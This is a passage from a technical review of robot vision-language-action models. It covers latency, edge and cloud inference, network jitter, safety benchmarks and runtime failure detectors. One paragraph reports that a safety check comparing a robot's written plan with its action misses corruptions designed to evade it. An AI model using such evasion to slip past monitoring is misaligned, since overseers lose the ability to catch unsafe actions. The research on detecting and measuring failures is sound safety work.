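Each chunk contains 48 actions, or 1.6 seconds of movement at 30 Hz. After the robot carries out the actions, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images so that prediction errors don't build up from one chunk to the next.

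The first version took 5.7 seconds per chunk on one GPU. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 150 ms, or about seven chunks a second, on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips. The two network passes in each refinement step now run on separate chips. When the direction of refinement barely changes between steps, the software reuses it, so the network computes only about four of the 16 steps. Faster kernels and 4-bit numbers save more time.

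Cutting four steps to one provides the last saving, from 350 to 150 ms, but it lowered the robot's average progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 52%. A version trained to find the right actions while its video is still noisy reached 74%. The remaining nine-point gap is smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on ten kinds of task from its training data, making 80 attempts in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects. It completed 62.2% of the work on average, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten kinds of task absent from the training data, such as untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%.

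These gains don't show how much extra computation at run time helps on its own, because DreamZero also learned from a different kind of data, web video. Most of the robot's failures came from errors in the model's predicted video, which the arm followed closely. The model also needs two data-centre chips, which is a lot of hardware, especially if several robots use it at once.

### Reasoning before acting

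A policy can also write out its reasoning before it computes a movement. For example, π0.5 writes a short line of text naming the next subtask. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that text is too coarse for controlling movement, because one sentence can cover many action chunks and have little bearing on what the arm must do right now. Their model instead generates sets of numbers and uses them to produce its actions.

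The model in *OneTwoVLA* (2025) switches between reasoning and acting. When acting, it uses its most recent reasoning. This saves time, but the reasoning can go out of date, just as an action chunk can.

A robot model that reasons can still fail when its camera images are noisy, even though a plan to pick up the tomato sauce should still apply when the image is grainy. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO, with 600 attempts per model in each condition. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't reason, DeepThinkVLA writes out its reasoning, and RD-VLA passes its internal numbers through the same part of the network 12 times. With strong random noise in the camera images, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 89.0% of attempts, DeepThinkVLA in 92.7% and RD-VLA in 14.8%. Without noise, all three succeeded in about 90% or more.

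The gap between the first two is small enough to be due to chance. In a more direct test, switching off DeepThinkVLA's reasoning lowered its success under noise by 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The model had always reasoned during training, so switching reasoning off should have put it at a disadvantage, yet the test still showed no clear benefit from reasoning. However, the test covered noisy images, not long tasks with many steps, where a written plan is more useful.

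Trinh and colleagues also varied the number of passes for RD-VLA. Without noise, it succeeded in 72.8% of attempts with four passes, 88.0% with eight and 89.2% with 12, so the last four passes added only 1.2 percentage points. They didn't make the model more sensitive to disturbed images either, so that weakness seems to come from its design rather than the amount of computation. Because the test included only one model of this kind, it is too early to conclude that the whole approach has the same weakness.

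Trinh and colleagues also examined whether software could use the written reasoning as a safety check by comparing the plan with the action that follows. The check caught almost all simple corruptions of the plan but did no better than chance against corruptions designed to get past it.

### A better decision or a newer one

Suppose a cup moves past the robot on a conveyor belt at 5 cm per second, the policy doesn't allow for the belt's movement, and the gripper misses if it is more than 1 cm off. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues timed π0.5 with CoVer on an RTX 5090. With one candidate action, the decision takes 63 ms and the cup moves 0.3 cm. With four, it takes 146 ms and the cup moves 0.7 cm. With 16, it takes 453 ms and the cup moves 2.3 cm, so the robot misses even if it has chosen the best grasp for the old image.

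Four candidates also give most of the benefit. On recorded situations, choosing among four reduced the action's error by 10%, compared with 11% for 16. The error figures and the timings come from separate tests, but together they suggest that a few candidates offer a better trade-off between error and time than many do.

Asynchronous execution does not remove the limit. With chunks of 50 actions at 50 Hz, real-time chunking can bridge a delay of at most 25 steps, or 0.5 seconds, and 16 candidates take up 23 of those steps. The PolaRiS tests used 40 candidates, which by the same timings would take about 1.1 seconds, so the robot would have to stop and wait for each chunk.

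The published gains from sampling come from robots that had time to wait before acting. Kwok, Agia and colleagues limited their study to static manipulation tasks. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure in which the robot takes an observation, compares the candidates, executes one and only then takes the next observation. They consider 1.3 decisions a second adequate for most tasks in which little moves by itself.

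DreamZero's robot keeps moving while the model computes, but most objects in its tests stayed still. Shaking hands, where the robot averaged 59.2% progress, may be an exception. These results don't show that sampling 16 actions helps a robot catch a ball.

The amount of computation can vary from one decision to the next. *ELASTIC* (Li, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) trains a small additional policy that sets how much computation the main policy uses. Suppose a robot is told to pick up a purple mug that stands next to a blue one. While the robot might still reach for either mug, several candidate actions are useful because one of them will probably go for the purple one. Just before contact, additional refinement steps are more useful because the grasp has to be precise.

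ELASTIC makes this choice repeatedly while the actions take shape. For each candidate, it decides how large the next refinement step should be or whether to drop the candidate altogether. It learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

r = Q(x, u) − αL − β(P − 1)

Q is the estimated value of action u in situation x, L is the number of steps the slowest candidate takes, and P is the average number of candidates in progress. The weights α and β set the penalty for computation. With β = 0.1, for instance, going from one candidate to ten adds 0.9 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the estimated value by more than 0.9.

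In simulation, ELASTIC did better than fixed settings that used the same amount of computation on average. On a real robot with π0.5, it succeeded as often as always choosing the best of ten candidates, with 34% less latency. This comparison doesn't show that ELASTIC is faster than plain π0.5.

The formula penalizes computation, but Li and colleagues treat the physical situation x as constant while the model computes. A refinement step therefore adds the same penalty whether the mug is standing on a table or sliding off it. To learn when to stop computing and act, the additional policy would have to train in scenes that keep changing during the computation.

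## Running the model on the robot, on a nearby server or in the cloud

Robot makers run the model in different places. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on a single H100 card elsewhere. A computer away from the robot can be an *edge server*, on the same site or local network, or a cloud server in a distant data centre. Either can be much faster than a computer that runs on the robot's battery, but the robot then needs a working network for every new action chunk.

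### One request and its reply

Most of the data in a request is images. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured the amount of image data from a pair of small robot arms running π0.5. The arms had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. Three cameras each took 30 images a second at 640 × 480 pixels. With lossless compression, which keeps every detail, the video took up about 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). A set of three images, one from each camera, comes to about 420 KB and takes 33 ms to send at that rate.

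H.264, a common video format that discards some detail, reduced the stream to 12 or 6.5 Mbit/s. At 12 Mbit/s, the same three images would need about 4 ms on a 100 Mbit/s connection. But the robot succeeded less often with compressed video. Pohland and colleagues report losses of up to nearly 20% from compression across this task and a mapping task. In the mapping task, a robot identified 59 objects at full quality. It found 85% of them when the images had a quarter of the pixels, and 71% when it sent one full-size image a second instead of 15.

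Sending fewer images may harm an action policy less than it harms a map. A robot that requests a chunk twice a second uses only two of the 30 images that each camera takes each second. Sending only those two would need roughly 7 Mbit/s without losing detail, although the figure depends on how much the compression relies on similarities between successive images.

The images travel by Wi-Fi or 5G to an access point or base station, then by cable to the server. Chiam and colleagues point out that mobile chips have historically favoured downloads, whereas a robot mainly uploads. At the server, the request may wait behind other robots' requests. The server then runs the model, which took about 60 ms for π0.5 on an A100 data-centre card. The reply is small; the 700 numbers in a π0.5 chunk take up less than 3 KB.

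### Average delay and jitter

The server usually has the shorter average delay. Pohland and colleagues measured about 144 ms per chunk on a Jetson Thor and 440 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, compared with 60 ms on the A100 server plus a network round trip of less than 15 ms. In 20 attempts with each computer, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with both the A100 and Thor, so the server's shorter delay did not improve success over Thor at this task. With Orin, the robot kept running out of actions, moved jerkily and succeeded in 30% of attempts.

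Running the model on a server also saves memory and power on the robot. Mapping, planning and navigation software and π0.5 together need about 50 GB of memory, more than the 32 GB on the Orin used in these tests. Pohland and colleagues estimate that Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, could run up to 160% longer on a battery charge, for a total of about six hours, if a Raspberry Pi that only transmits data replaced its large onboard computer.

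To simulate a worse network, they added a random delay in each direction, with an average of 10 ms and a standard deviation of 15 ms. With π0.5 on an edge workstation, success at the tape task fell from 80% to 70%. If they again made 20 attempts, that is two fewer successes, which could easily be chance. In a navigation task, where a wheeled robot had to avoid an unexpected obstacle behind a corner, success fell from 100% to 80%. Although success fell in both tasks, the results are weak evidence that a few tens of milliseconds matter. The tape robot used real-time chunking, and Black, Galliker and Levine's robots lost no throughput with an extra 200 ms of delay when they used the same method.

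Jitter could explain part of the difference, since the added delay varied by more than its own average. Real-time chunking freezes enough actions to cover the longest of the last ten delays. Suppose a robot executes an action every 20 ms, and nine replies take 80 ms but the tenth takes 300 ms. The software has frozen four actions, but the robot executes 15 before the late chunk arrives. The new chunk did not have to match the last 11 of those actions, so the arm may jerk. The software then freezes 15 actions for each of the next ten requests, even if the replies are fast again. The average delay over the ten replies is 102 ms. An onboard computer that always takes 144 ms is slower on average, but the software never has to freeze more than eight actions.

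Busy wireless networks make latency vary. Pohland and colleagues had several devices upload 50 Mbit/s each over Wi-Fi and timed short test messages from another device. As they added devices, the average round trip rose to almost 25 ms and its standard deviation to as much as 50 ms. Their network had central scheduling and no interference from neighbouring access points, advantages that home networks often lack.

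A moving robot also has to switch between access points, or between Wi-Fi and 5G. Chiam and colleagues say a typical handover uses up the whole time allowed for a reply, but they give no measurements. During an outage, no reply arrives, so the robot needs a local fallback.

Onboard computers have jitter too. In the navigation task, the small Jetson Orin Nano updated its map about as fast on average as the larger computers, but some updates took up to half a second. With this computer, the robot avoided the obstacle in only 14 of 20 attempts.

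### Reliability in unfamiliar homes

The slowest replies matter more as the robot becomes more reliable at the task itself. Sunday, an American company, makes a home robot called Memo that folds laundry. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports 778 successes in 785 attempts, or 99.1%. The test homes were absent from the training data, and the robot received no demonstrations or training in them. Trained annotators graded each fold from video. Success ranged from 94.7% for blouses to 100% for shorts and several other types of garment.

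A successful fold took 2 minutes and 19 seconds on average. A robot that requested one chunk a second from a server would make 139 requests per garment. If one reply in a hundred were late, about three-quarters of garments would involve at least one late reply. Most of these would presumably cause only a pause. But if every late reply ruined a fold, a rate of one in 15,000 would cause as many failures through the network alone as Sunday recorded in total.

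Sunday does not report what caused the seven failures or which computer ran the policy. Chiam and colleagues expect smaller companies such as Sunday to start with models that fit on a Jetson or a consumer graphics card. That would suit a robot meant to work in homes that have not been prepared for it, because the company cannot control a customer's Wi-Fi.

### Sharing a server between robots

A robot that runs π0.5 uses the graphics card only in short bursts, so several robots can share one. The server can process their requests as a *batch*, so that the card reads the model's weights once for all of them. Pohland and colleagues measured 63 ms for one π0.5 request on the A100, 96 ms for a batch of two and 158 ms for a batch of four. If their requests arrive together, four robots can share an A100 and get their chunks only about 10% later than if each had its own Thor. Otherwise, some requests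 have to wait, either for the rest of the batch to arrive or for the card to finish earlier requests.

Sharing a graphics card with other kinds of work causes longer delays. When π0.5 shared the A100 with mapping software, its inference time rose by 75% under the default scheduling and by 230% when both programs ran without limits. Restricting the mapping software to a tenth of the card's processors reduced the increase to 3%, but each map update then took 261% longer.

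Chiam and colleagues argue for much more sharing of chips between robots. They ran DreamZero, the model that predicts video along with its actions, on a B300, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. A single request already uses the chip's full computing speed, so batching doesn't help and the chip serves the robots one after another. Each chunk contains 1.6 seconds of movement, which they treat as the time limit for a reply. With seven robots, 99% of replies took at most 1.16 seconds, and none missed the limit during the run. They assumed an on-site server with a network round trip of 10 ms, so the result doesn't account for a busy Wi-Fi network.

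If robots sharing a chip each send a request every 1.6 seconds and one inference takes 200 ms, seven robots keep the chip busy for 1.4 of every 1.6 seconds. A request that arrives when the chip is idle gets its reply after 210 ms, while one that arrives just behind four others waits about a second. An eighth robot would fill the remaining time, leaving none to clear the queue after a delay.

The estimate of seven robots per chip depends on settings that may make the robots perform badly. Chiam and colleagues used one refinement step without the retraining that DreamZero needs for this, and they did not test the quality of the movements. In Ye and colleagues' tests, this shortcut made the robot much worse at clearing a table. Four steps take more than twice as long, so each chip would serve only about three robots.

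The time limit of 1.6 seconds is also generous, because it applies only if the robot then carries out the whole chunk from the beginning, including actions planned for moments that have already passed. Real-time chunking can cover a delay of at most half a chunk, here 0.8 seconds, so a reply after 1.16 seconds would be too late.

Chiam and colleagues also compare the chip production capacity each approach needs. They estimate that a shared chip takes less advanced silicon per robot than individual Thors once it serves more than about seven robots, and less memory once it serves more than about five. With seven robots sharing a chip, DreamZero would therefore use about as much advanced silicon per robot as individual Thors.

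They expect sharing to work better for ordinary VLAs, with throughput rising almost in proportion to the batch size. But Pohland and colleagues found that a batch of four raised π0.5's throughput on an A100 by a factor of only 1.6.

### Dividing the model between robot and server

A robot can also run part of the model on board. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, has a large backbone in the cloud and a small action decoder on the robot. According to Google's technical report, the backbone responds in under 160 ms, and the whole cycle from camera image to action chunk takes about 250 ms. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* attributes the 250 ms to a later version that runs entirely on the robot, but the figure may come from the first model.

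That later version, Gemini Robotics On-Device, needs no network. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compares it with the original in Google's own tests. Both were trained on fewer than 100 examples for each of seven dexterous tasks, such as zipping up a lunch box. The original succeeded in 80% of attempts and On-Device in about 68%. The gap was smaller in some tests with unfamiliar objects and scenes. A successor based on Gemma, Google's family of smaller models, followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists it as available only to selected testers.

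*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents CloudEdgeVLA, a model split between the cloud and the robot that tolerates much longer delays. The cloud part has 7 billion parameters and turns an image and the instruction into *features*, lists of numbers that describe the scene and the task. The robot computes its actions from the latest features it has received and a current camera image. If new features arrive late, it keeps using the old ones with new images rather than waiting for the cloud.

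The model has to learn which information can safely be old. During training, the cloud part processes the current image and an image from up to 20 steps earlier in the same recording. The robot's part receives the current image both times and has to produce the recorded action a in both cases. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ)·|â_fresh − a| + λ·|â_stale − a|

where â_fresh is the action computed with features from the current image, â_stale is the action computed with features from the old one, and λ sets how much the old features count. Since the position of the gripper in an old image is a poor guide to the current action, the cloud part has an incentive to supply more lasting information, such as which object to pick up. The robot's part learns to get positions from the current image.

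Peng and colleagues tested this on the LIBERO tasks with delays that varied randomly between one and 40 steps. The longest delay in training was 20 steps. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on average, compared with about 96% without delay. VLASH, which predicts the arm's position but receives no current image, succeeded in less than 2%. The current image explains only part of CloudEdgeVLA's advantage over VLASH. On one group of tasks with delays of up to ten steps, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 94.2% of attempts with its local camera feed and 80.6% without it, while VLASH succeeded in 62.8%.

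They also had a real arm put a toy bear into a box, with ten attempts per condition. In half the conditions, they moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. With an extra second of network delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded eight times with a fixed target and seven times with a moving one, while VLASH never succeeded. However, the robot's part of the model ran on a workstation with an RTX 5080 graphics card, so the test doesn't show that a battery-powered computer would be fast enough. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that even information about the task can become out of date during a long disconnection.

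CloudEdgeVLA sends the robot less data than the divided version of π0 that Jiang and colleagues studied, and the robot doesn't wait for it. This may explain why these results seem to contradict theirs. They found that dividing π0 between a robot and a server would usually be slower than running it all on a Thor. In their version, the action expert cannot start until the robot has downloaded the language model's intermediate results for the current images, which their memory estimates imply are about 14 MB for each set of three images. CloudEdgeVLA sends features for only 56 positions, one for each of seven numbers in eight actions. At 4,096 numbers per position and two bytes per number, that is less than 0.5 MB.

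The first Gemini Robotics model is also consistent with Jiang and colleagues, because it takes 250 ms, longer than π0 takes on a Thor. Dividing the model lets a robot use a backbone too large for its onboard hardware, but doesn't make the robot respond faster.

### Choosing where to send a request

A mobile robot can also choose where it contacts the server. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, studied a wheeled robot that gets its next waypoint, a position 5 to 6 metres ahead, from a model in the cloud. The robot moves at up to 0.22 m/s, so it takes at least 23 seconds to cover 5 metres. If it reaches its current waypoint before the next one arrives, it has to stop.

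The software first estimates how long a request would take from a given place r:

T(r) = T_up(r) + T_down(r) + T_infer + β·σ

T_up and T_down are the times for sending the request and receiving the reply, T_infer is the inference time predicted from recent requests, and σ measures how far off those predictions have been. The factor β sets the size of the safety margin.

Upload time depends heavily on where the robot is. In Liu and colleagues' model, sending 5 MB of images takes about 0.4 seconds at a signal strength of −80 dBm. At −84 dBm, a slightly weaker signal, it takes 8.6 seconds because the connection slows down and half of the data packets fail. Adding 6 seconds of inference brings the whole request close to the robot's 15-second timeout.

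The software therefore looks for a place on the way to the current waypoint where the signal is at least −84 dBm. From there, the robot must be able to reach a second place before the waypoint, with enough signal to receive the reply, and arrive at about the time the reply is due or later. Among the places that meet these conditions, the software picks the one that adds the least travel time. The waypoint itself can be in an area with no usable signal.

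Liu and colleagues tested this method in simulation, using signal strengths measured in a real building and 55 runs for each waypoint distance. With it, the robot reached its goal in 94.5% to 100% of runs, and less than 1% of its requests failed. When the robot waited until it had stopped at each waypoint to send a request, it reached the goal in 33% to 42% of runs. It often failed because the waypoint was in a corridor with a weak signal. When it sent requests early but didn't choose where to send them from, it reached the goal in 65.5% to 90.9% of runs, and 14% to 19% of its requests failed.

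These tests favour the method because the planner and the simulated network used the same fixed signal map. In a real building, the signal changes with people, closed doors and other network users. The method suits a planner that the robot consults every 20 seconds or so, not a policy that needs a new chunk every half second.

### Dependence on the provider

A robot that relies on the cloud can also stop working because the company behind it fails. Moxie, a small robot for children that cost about $800, held conversations using a language model in the cloud. In December 2024, its maker, the American company Embodied, announced that it was closing after losing an expected investment. It said the robots would stop working once its servers shut down.

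Embodied later released an update that lets owners connect Moxie to OpenMoxie, free software that runs on their own computer. OpenMoxie still uses an outside company's language model for conversation, so the robot still depends on a cloud provider. A robot that runs its whole policy on board could keep moving after its maker closed, but it would no longer get improvements or corrections from the company.

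## Measuring unsafe behaviour and detecting failures during a run

Most success rates for robots come from a check at the end of the run, such as whether the plate is in the tub. A robot that knocks a glass off the table on the way still passes. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to record the whole movement and decide in advance what counts as unsafe.

### Runs that succeed but are unsafe

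In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured unsafe behaviour by 24 policies on existing simulated tasks. They count a run as unsafe if it breaks any of eight rules. Three rules limit contact forces to 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kg. The others prohibit moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15°, letting it slip 2 cm down in the gripper, overloading a joint, and hitting the robot's own arm. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

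On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but 18 to 28% of their runs were unsafe. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of its runs, but in 21.4% of all runs it reached the goal and broke a rule. On the kitchen tasks of another benchmark, RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of successful runs were unsafe, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there (81.9%) but ranked sixth of nine for safety, and half of its runs were unsafe.

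Some of these violations are too minor to worry an owner. A bowl that moves 6 mm breaks a rule, and in one kitchen task every policy broke a rule in every successful run, which suggests that the rules may be too strict for that task. Fan and colleagues therefore also score severity. They divide the excess over the limit by a fixed scale and cap the result at 1, so a force of 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5, and 400 N or more scores 1. On LIBERO, 7.1% of runs completed the task but had a severity score of 1, although moving a neighbouring object by 1 cm is enough to reach that score.

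The simulator's contact forces are also inexact because it smooths out brief impacts. In a test on a real arm that covered two types of violation, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. With so few runs, this result is compatible with a true rate of 6 to 34%.

Ordinary training does not discourage these violations if the robot still reaches the goal. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successful runs that began from the same position and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe ones. On LIBERO-Spatial, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

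In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built new scenes around hazards, including moving obstacles and a human hand holding an object. Any safety violation ends the run as a failure. They first trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. π0.5 did best overall but succeeded in only 51 to 59% of runs on the tasks with a human hand.

Most of its failures there were harmless. At the hardest level, 48.7% of runs failed but only 10.0% ended in a collision. In other failed runs, VLAs stopped, wavered until time ran out or picked up the wrong object. In a separate test with obstacles on the table, rearranging the objects barely changed π0.5's success rate (58.0% before, 56.3% after) but more than doubled its collision rate, from 2.7% to 6.3%, an increase that an engineer who checked only success would have missed.

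### Instructions whose harm depends on meaning

A robot can stay within every force limit and still create a hazard, for example by putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise this kind of danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark, which included questions based on injuries that hospitals reported. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether a model can judge the risk of injury, stay within the limits of a particular robot and notice danger developing in a video.

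According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested broke the robot's limits in at least 30% of cases. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025. Jindal and colleagues also found that models did worse with images and video than with text, and that small models and those given little computation typically did worse. The fast models that suit a robot may therefore be the most likely to overlook a hazard.

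The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out alongside Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *ARC* describes it as a test of the model's behaviour that does not determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

Other groups have tested newer models and found large differences between them. On the RoboRisk benchmark in *LEASH* (2026), the rate of harmful outcomes ranged from 9% to 77% across six models. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a test in which six current models received unsafe instructions. Four, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

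Refusals become rarer when the danger is less obvious. Cui and colleagues tested two scene-reasoning models on still images paired with unsafe instructions. One, RoboBrain2.0, refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. The score counts only refusals of unsafe instructions, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

### When a delay and a turned camera combine

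*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that changes to the scene or the images reduced the safety of VLAs far more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did. Researchers usually run such tests as if the model answered instantly, and they usually test the effects of delay without changing the scene from training.

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, varied delay and camera angle together. They used a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO and the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which a simulated arm puts a black bowl on a plate. The arm executed 10 actions from each chunk, one every 50 ms. They rotated the main camera around the table by 0°, 30°, 45° or 60°, left the wrist camera unchanged, and delayed each chunk by 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 ms. They tested each of the 20 combinations from the same 200 starting situations with the same random noise, for 4,000 runs.

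A run counted as a violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, the furniture or the table with more than 150 N. In one of the 200 situations, the robot succeeded safely with either a 400 ms delay or the camera turned by 60°. With both at once, the arm swept across the table, moved a second bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 N.

The share of runs with a violation was:

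| Camera angle | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (as in training) | 4.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 30° | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| 45° | 6.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 60° | 21.5% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% |

With the familiar view, a delay of 400 ms added 3.5 percentage points. With the camera turned by 60°, the same delay added 37. Liu and Thapa Magar measure the difference with an *interaction* term:

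I = R(E, C) − R(E, 0) − R(0, C) + R(0, 0)

R is the violation rate, E is the change in the scene, C is the delay, and 0 means normal conditions. This gives I = 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. If the two effects had added up, the violation rate would have been 25% instead of 58.5%.

The interaction was clearly positive for every combination of an angle of at least 45° and a delay of at least 100 ms. At 60° and 400 ms, it was positive in all ten tasks. At 60°, the success rate fell from 57.5% without delay to 6.0% with a 400 ms delay, and the share of failures that involved a violation rose from 44% to 62%.

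### Why the combined risk exceeds the sum

A robot usually has some margin for error, such as the gap between its arm and the next bowl. Suppose a turned camera uses up an amount u_E of this margin and a delay uses up u_C. A violation occurs if together they exceed the margin available in that run, so

R(E, C) = F(u_E + u_C)

where F(u) is the probability that the available margin is smaller than u.

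For example, suppose the gap varies between 0 and 10 cm from run to run, narrow gaps are rarer than wide ones, and the probability that the gap is smaller than u cm is F(u) = (u/10)². If the turned camera shifts the arm by 3 cm, the arm hits the bowl in 9% of runs. A delay that shifts it by 3 cm also causes a collision in 9%. With both, the shift is 6 cm and the arm hits the bowl in 36% of runs, twice the sum of the separate risks. The shifts add up to 6 cm, but the combined risk is higher than the sum because gaps between 3 and 6 cm are three times as common as gaps below 3 cm.

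This works only while F curves upwards, as it does when most runs have spare margin. If each error were 8 cm, either one alone would cause a collision in 64% of runs. The two together could not exceed 100%, which is less than the 128% obtained by adding their separate rates.

The turned camera could also make the delay more harmful. At 60°, successive chunks disagreed about twice as much as with the familiar view, and outdated actions may matter more when the policy keeps changing its plan. But at a given camera angle, the delay didn't do the most harm in the runs with the most disagreement. It raised the violation rate by 19 points in the third of runs with the most disagreement, 25 points in the middle third and 16 points in the lowest. The experiment clearly shows the interaction but doesn't establish its cause.

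### How far these results apply

Liu and Thapa Magar tested one policy on one group of simulated tasks, keeping each delay constant throughout a run. Their robot used plain asynchronous execution, without the real-time chunking that kept real robots working smoothly under similar delays. They expect better handling of delay to reduce the interaction but not remove it, though they have not tested this. The fine-tuning data also came from one fixed camera position, so training with varied views would probably help.

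The delays are realistic. Generating one chunk took 221 ms on the study's RTX 3080, and Pohland and colleagues measured 440 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin. A 60° turn is more extreme. At 30°, even a 400 ms delay produced an interaction of only 6.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The violation rates also depend on the rules. With the familiar view and no delay, Liu and Thapa Magar counted 4.5% of runs as violations, whereas Fan and colleagues found 15% of π0.5's runs unsafe on the same group of tasks. Much of the gap presumably comes from the limit for moving a neighbouring object, which was 2 cm in the first test and 5 mm in the second. In Liu and Thapa Magar's test, unsafe successes stayed between 0.5 and 5% of runs in every combination of conditions, although they had predicted an increase as conditions worsened. Most of the violations they counted occurred in runs that failed.

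### Signals of a failing run

A simulator reports every contact force, but a working robot may have only its cameras, its joint sensors and the policy's calculations. A *failure detector* uses data from these sources to estimate during a run whether the policy is failing.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) detect failures from the policy's *internal features*, the numbers in its last layer just before it turns them into actions. They noticed that these features often look similar in failed runs, even when the tasks differ. A small network with one or two layers converts the features from each inference into a failure score. It learns from successful and failed runs, labelled only by how each ended. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond.

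In LIBERO, failed runs last longer than successful ones because the simulator stops as soon as the robot reaches the goal. A detector that only measured elapsed time would therefore look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing runs of each task over the same length of time.

The SAFE paper tested its failure detector on tasks that the detector had not seen in training. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. One version of SAFE averaged 78% in simulation. On a real arm running π0-FAST, no method tested exceeded 64%.

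The detection rate these figures imply depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for successful and failed runs followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs would catch about 29% of failures at a ROC-AUC of 78% and about 13% at 64%.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed runs by combining two signals. The first is the distance between the current features f and those in the policy's training data:

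D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training features, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If a single feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3.5 is three standard deviations from the average, so D² = 9. A large distance means that the situation's features are unlike those in the training data. Seligmann and colleagues always compute the features from the same starting noise, so that random differences between chunks don't affect the distance.

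The second signal is disagreement between successive chunks. Where two chunks cover the same moments, the software measures the distance between their predicted gripper paths and divides it by the range of the movement, because a 1 cm error matters more in a slow, precise motion. A single change of plan can be harmless, so the software smooths the result over time. The detector raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold. On an RTX 5090, the detector increased π0.5's inference time from 77 to 78 ms.

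Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy and task. The table shows *average precision* for π0.5, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different threshold settings:

| Task | Feature distance | Chunk disagreement | Both signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
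| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Chunk disagreement works well when a failing robot makes jerky movements, but feature distance works better when the robot keeps repeating the same failed attempt. For π0.5, using both signals beat chunk disagreement alone on only three of the six tasks. The scores are hard to compare across tasks because a random detector's average precision equals the robot's failure rate on that task.

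Neither signal is likely to detect when a robot confidently does the wrong thing, such as stopping halfway or ignoring the instruction. Real-time chunking could weaken the second signal, because it makes successive chunks agree where they meet even if the policy is failing.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Both groups use *conformal prediction* to decide how high a score has to be before it triggers an alarm. In a simple version, a developer collects n successful runs, notes the highest failure score in each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score at position

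k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of the runs' highest scores. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions among them, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and exceeding the threshold. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution.

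Gu and colleagues set the threshold at each moment of a run to the average score for that moment plus a margin. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because their runs vary too much in length.

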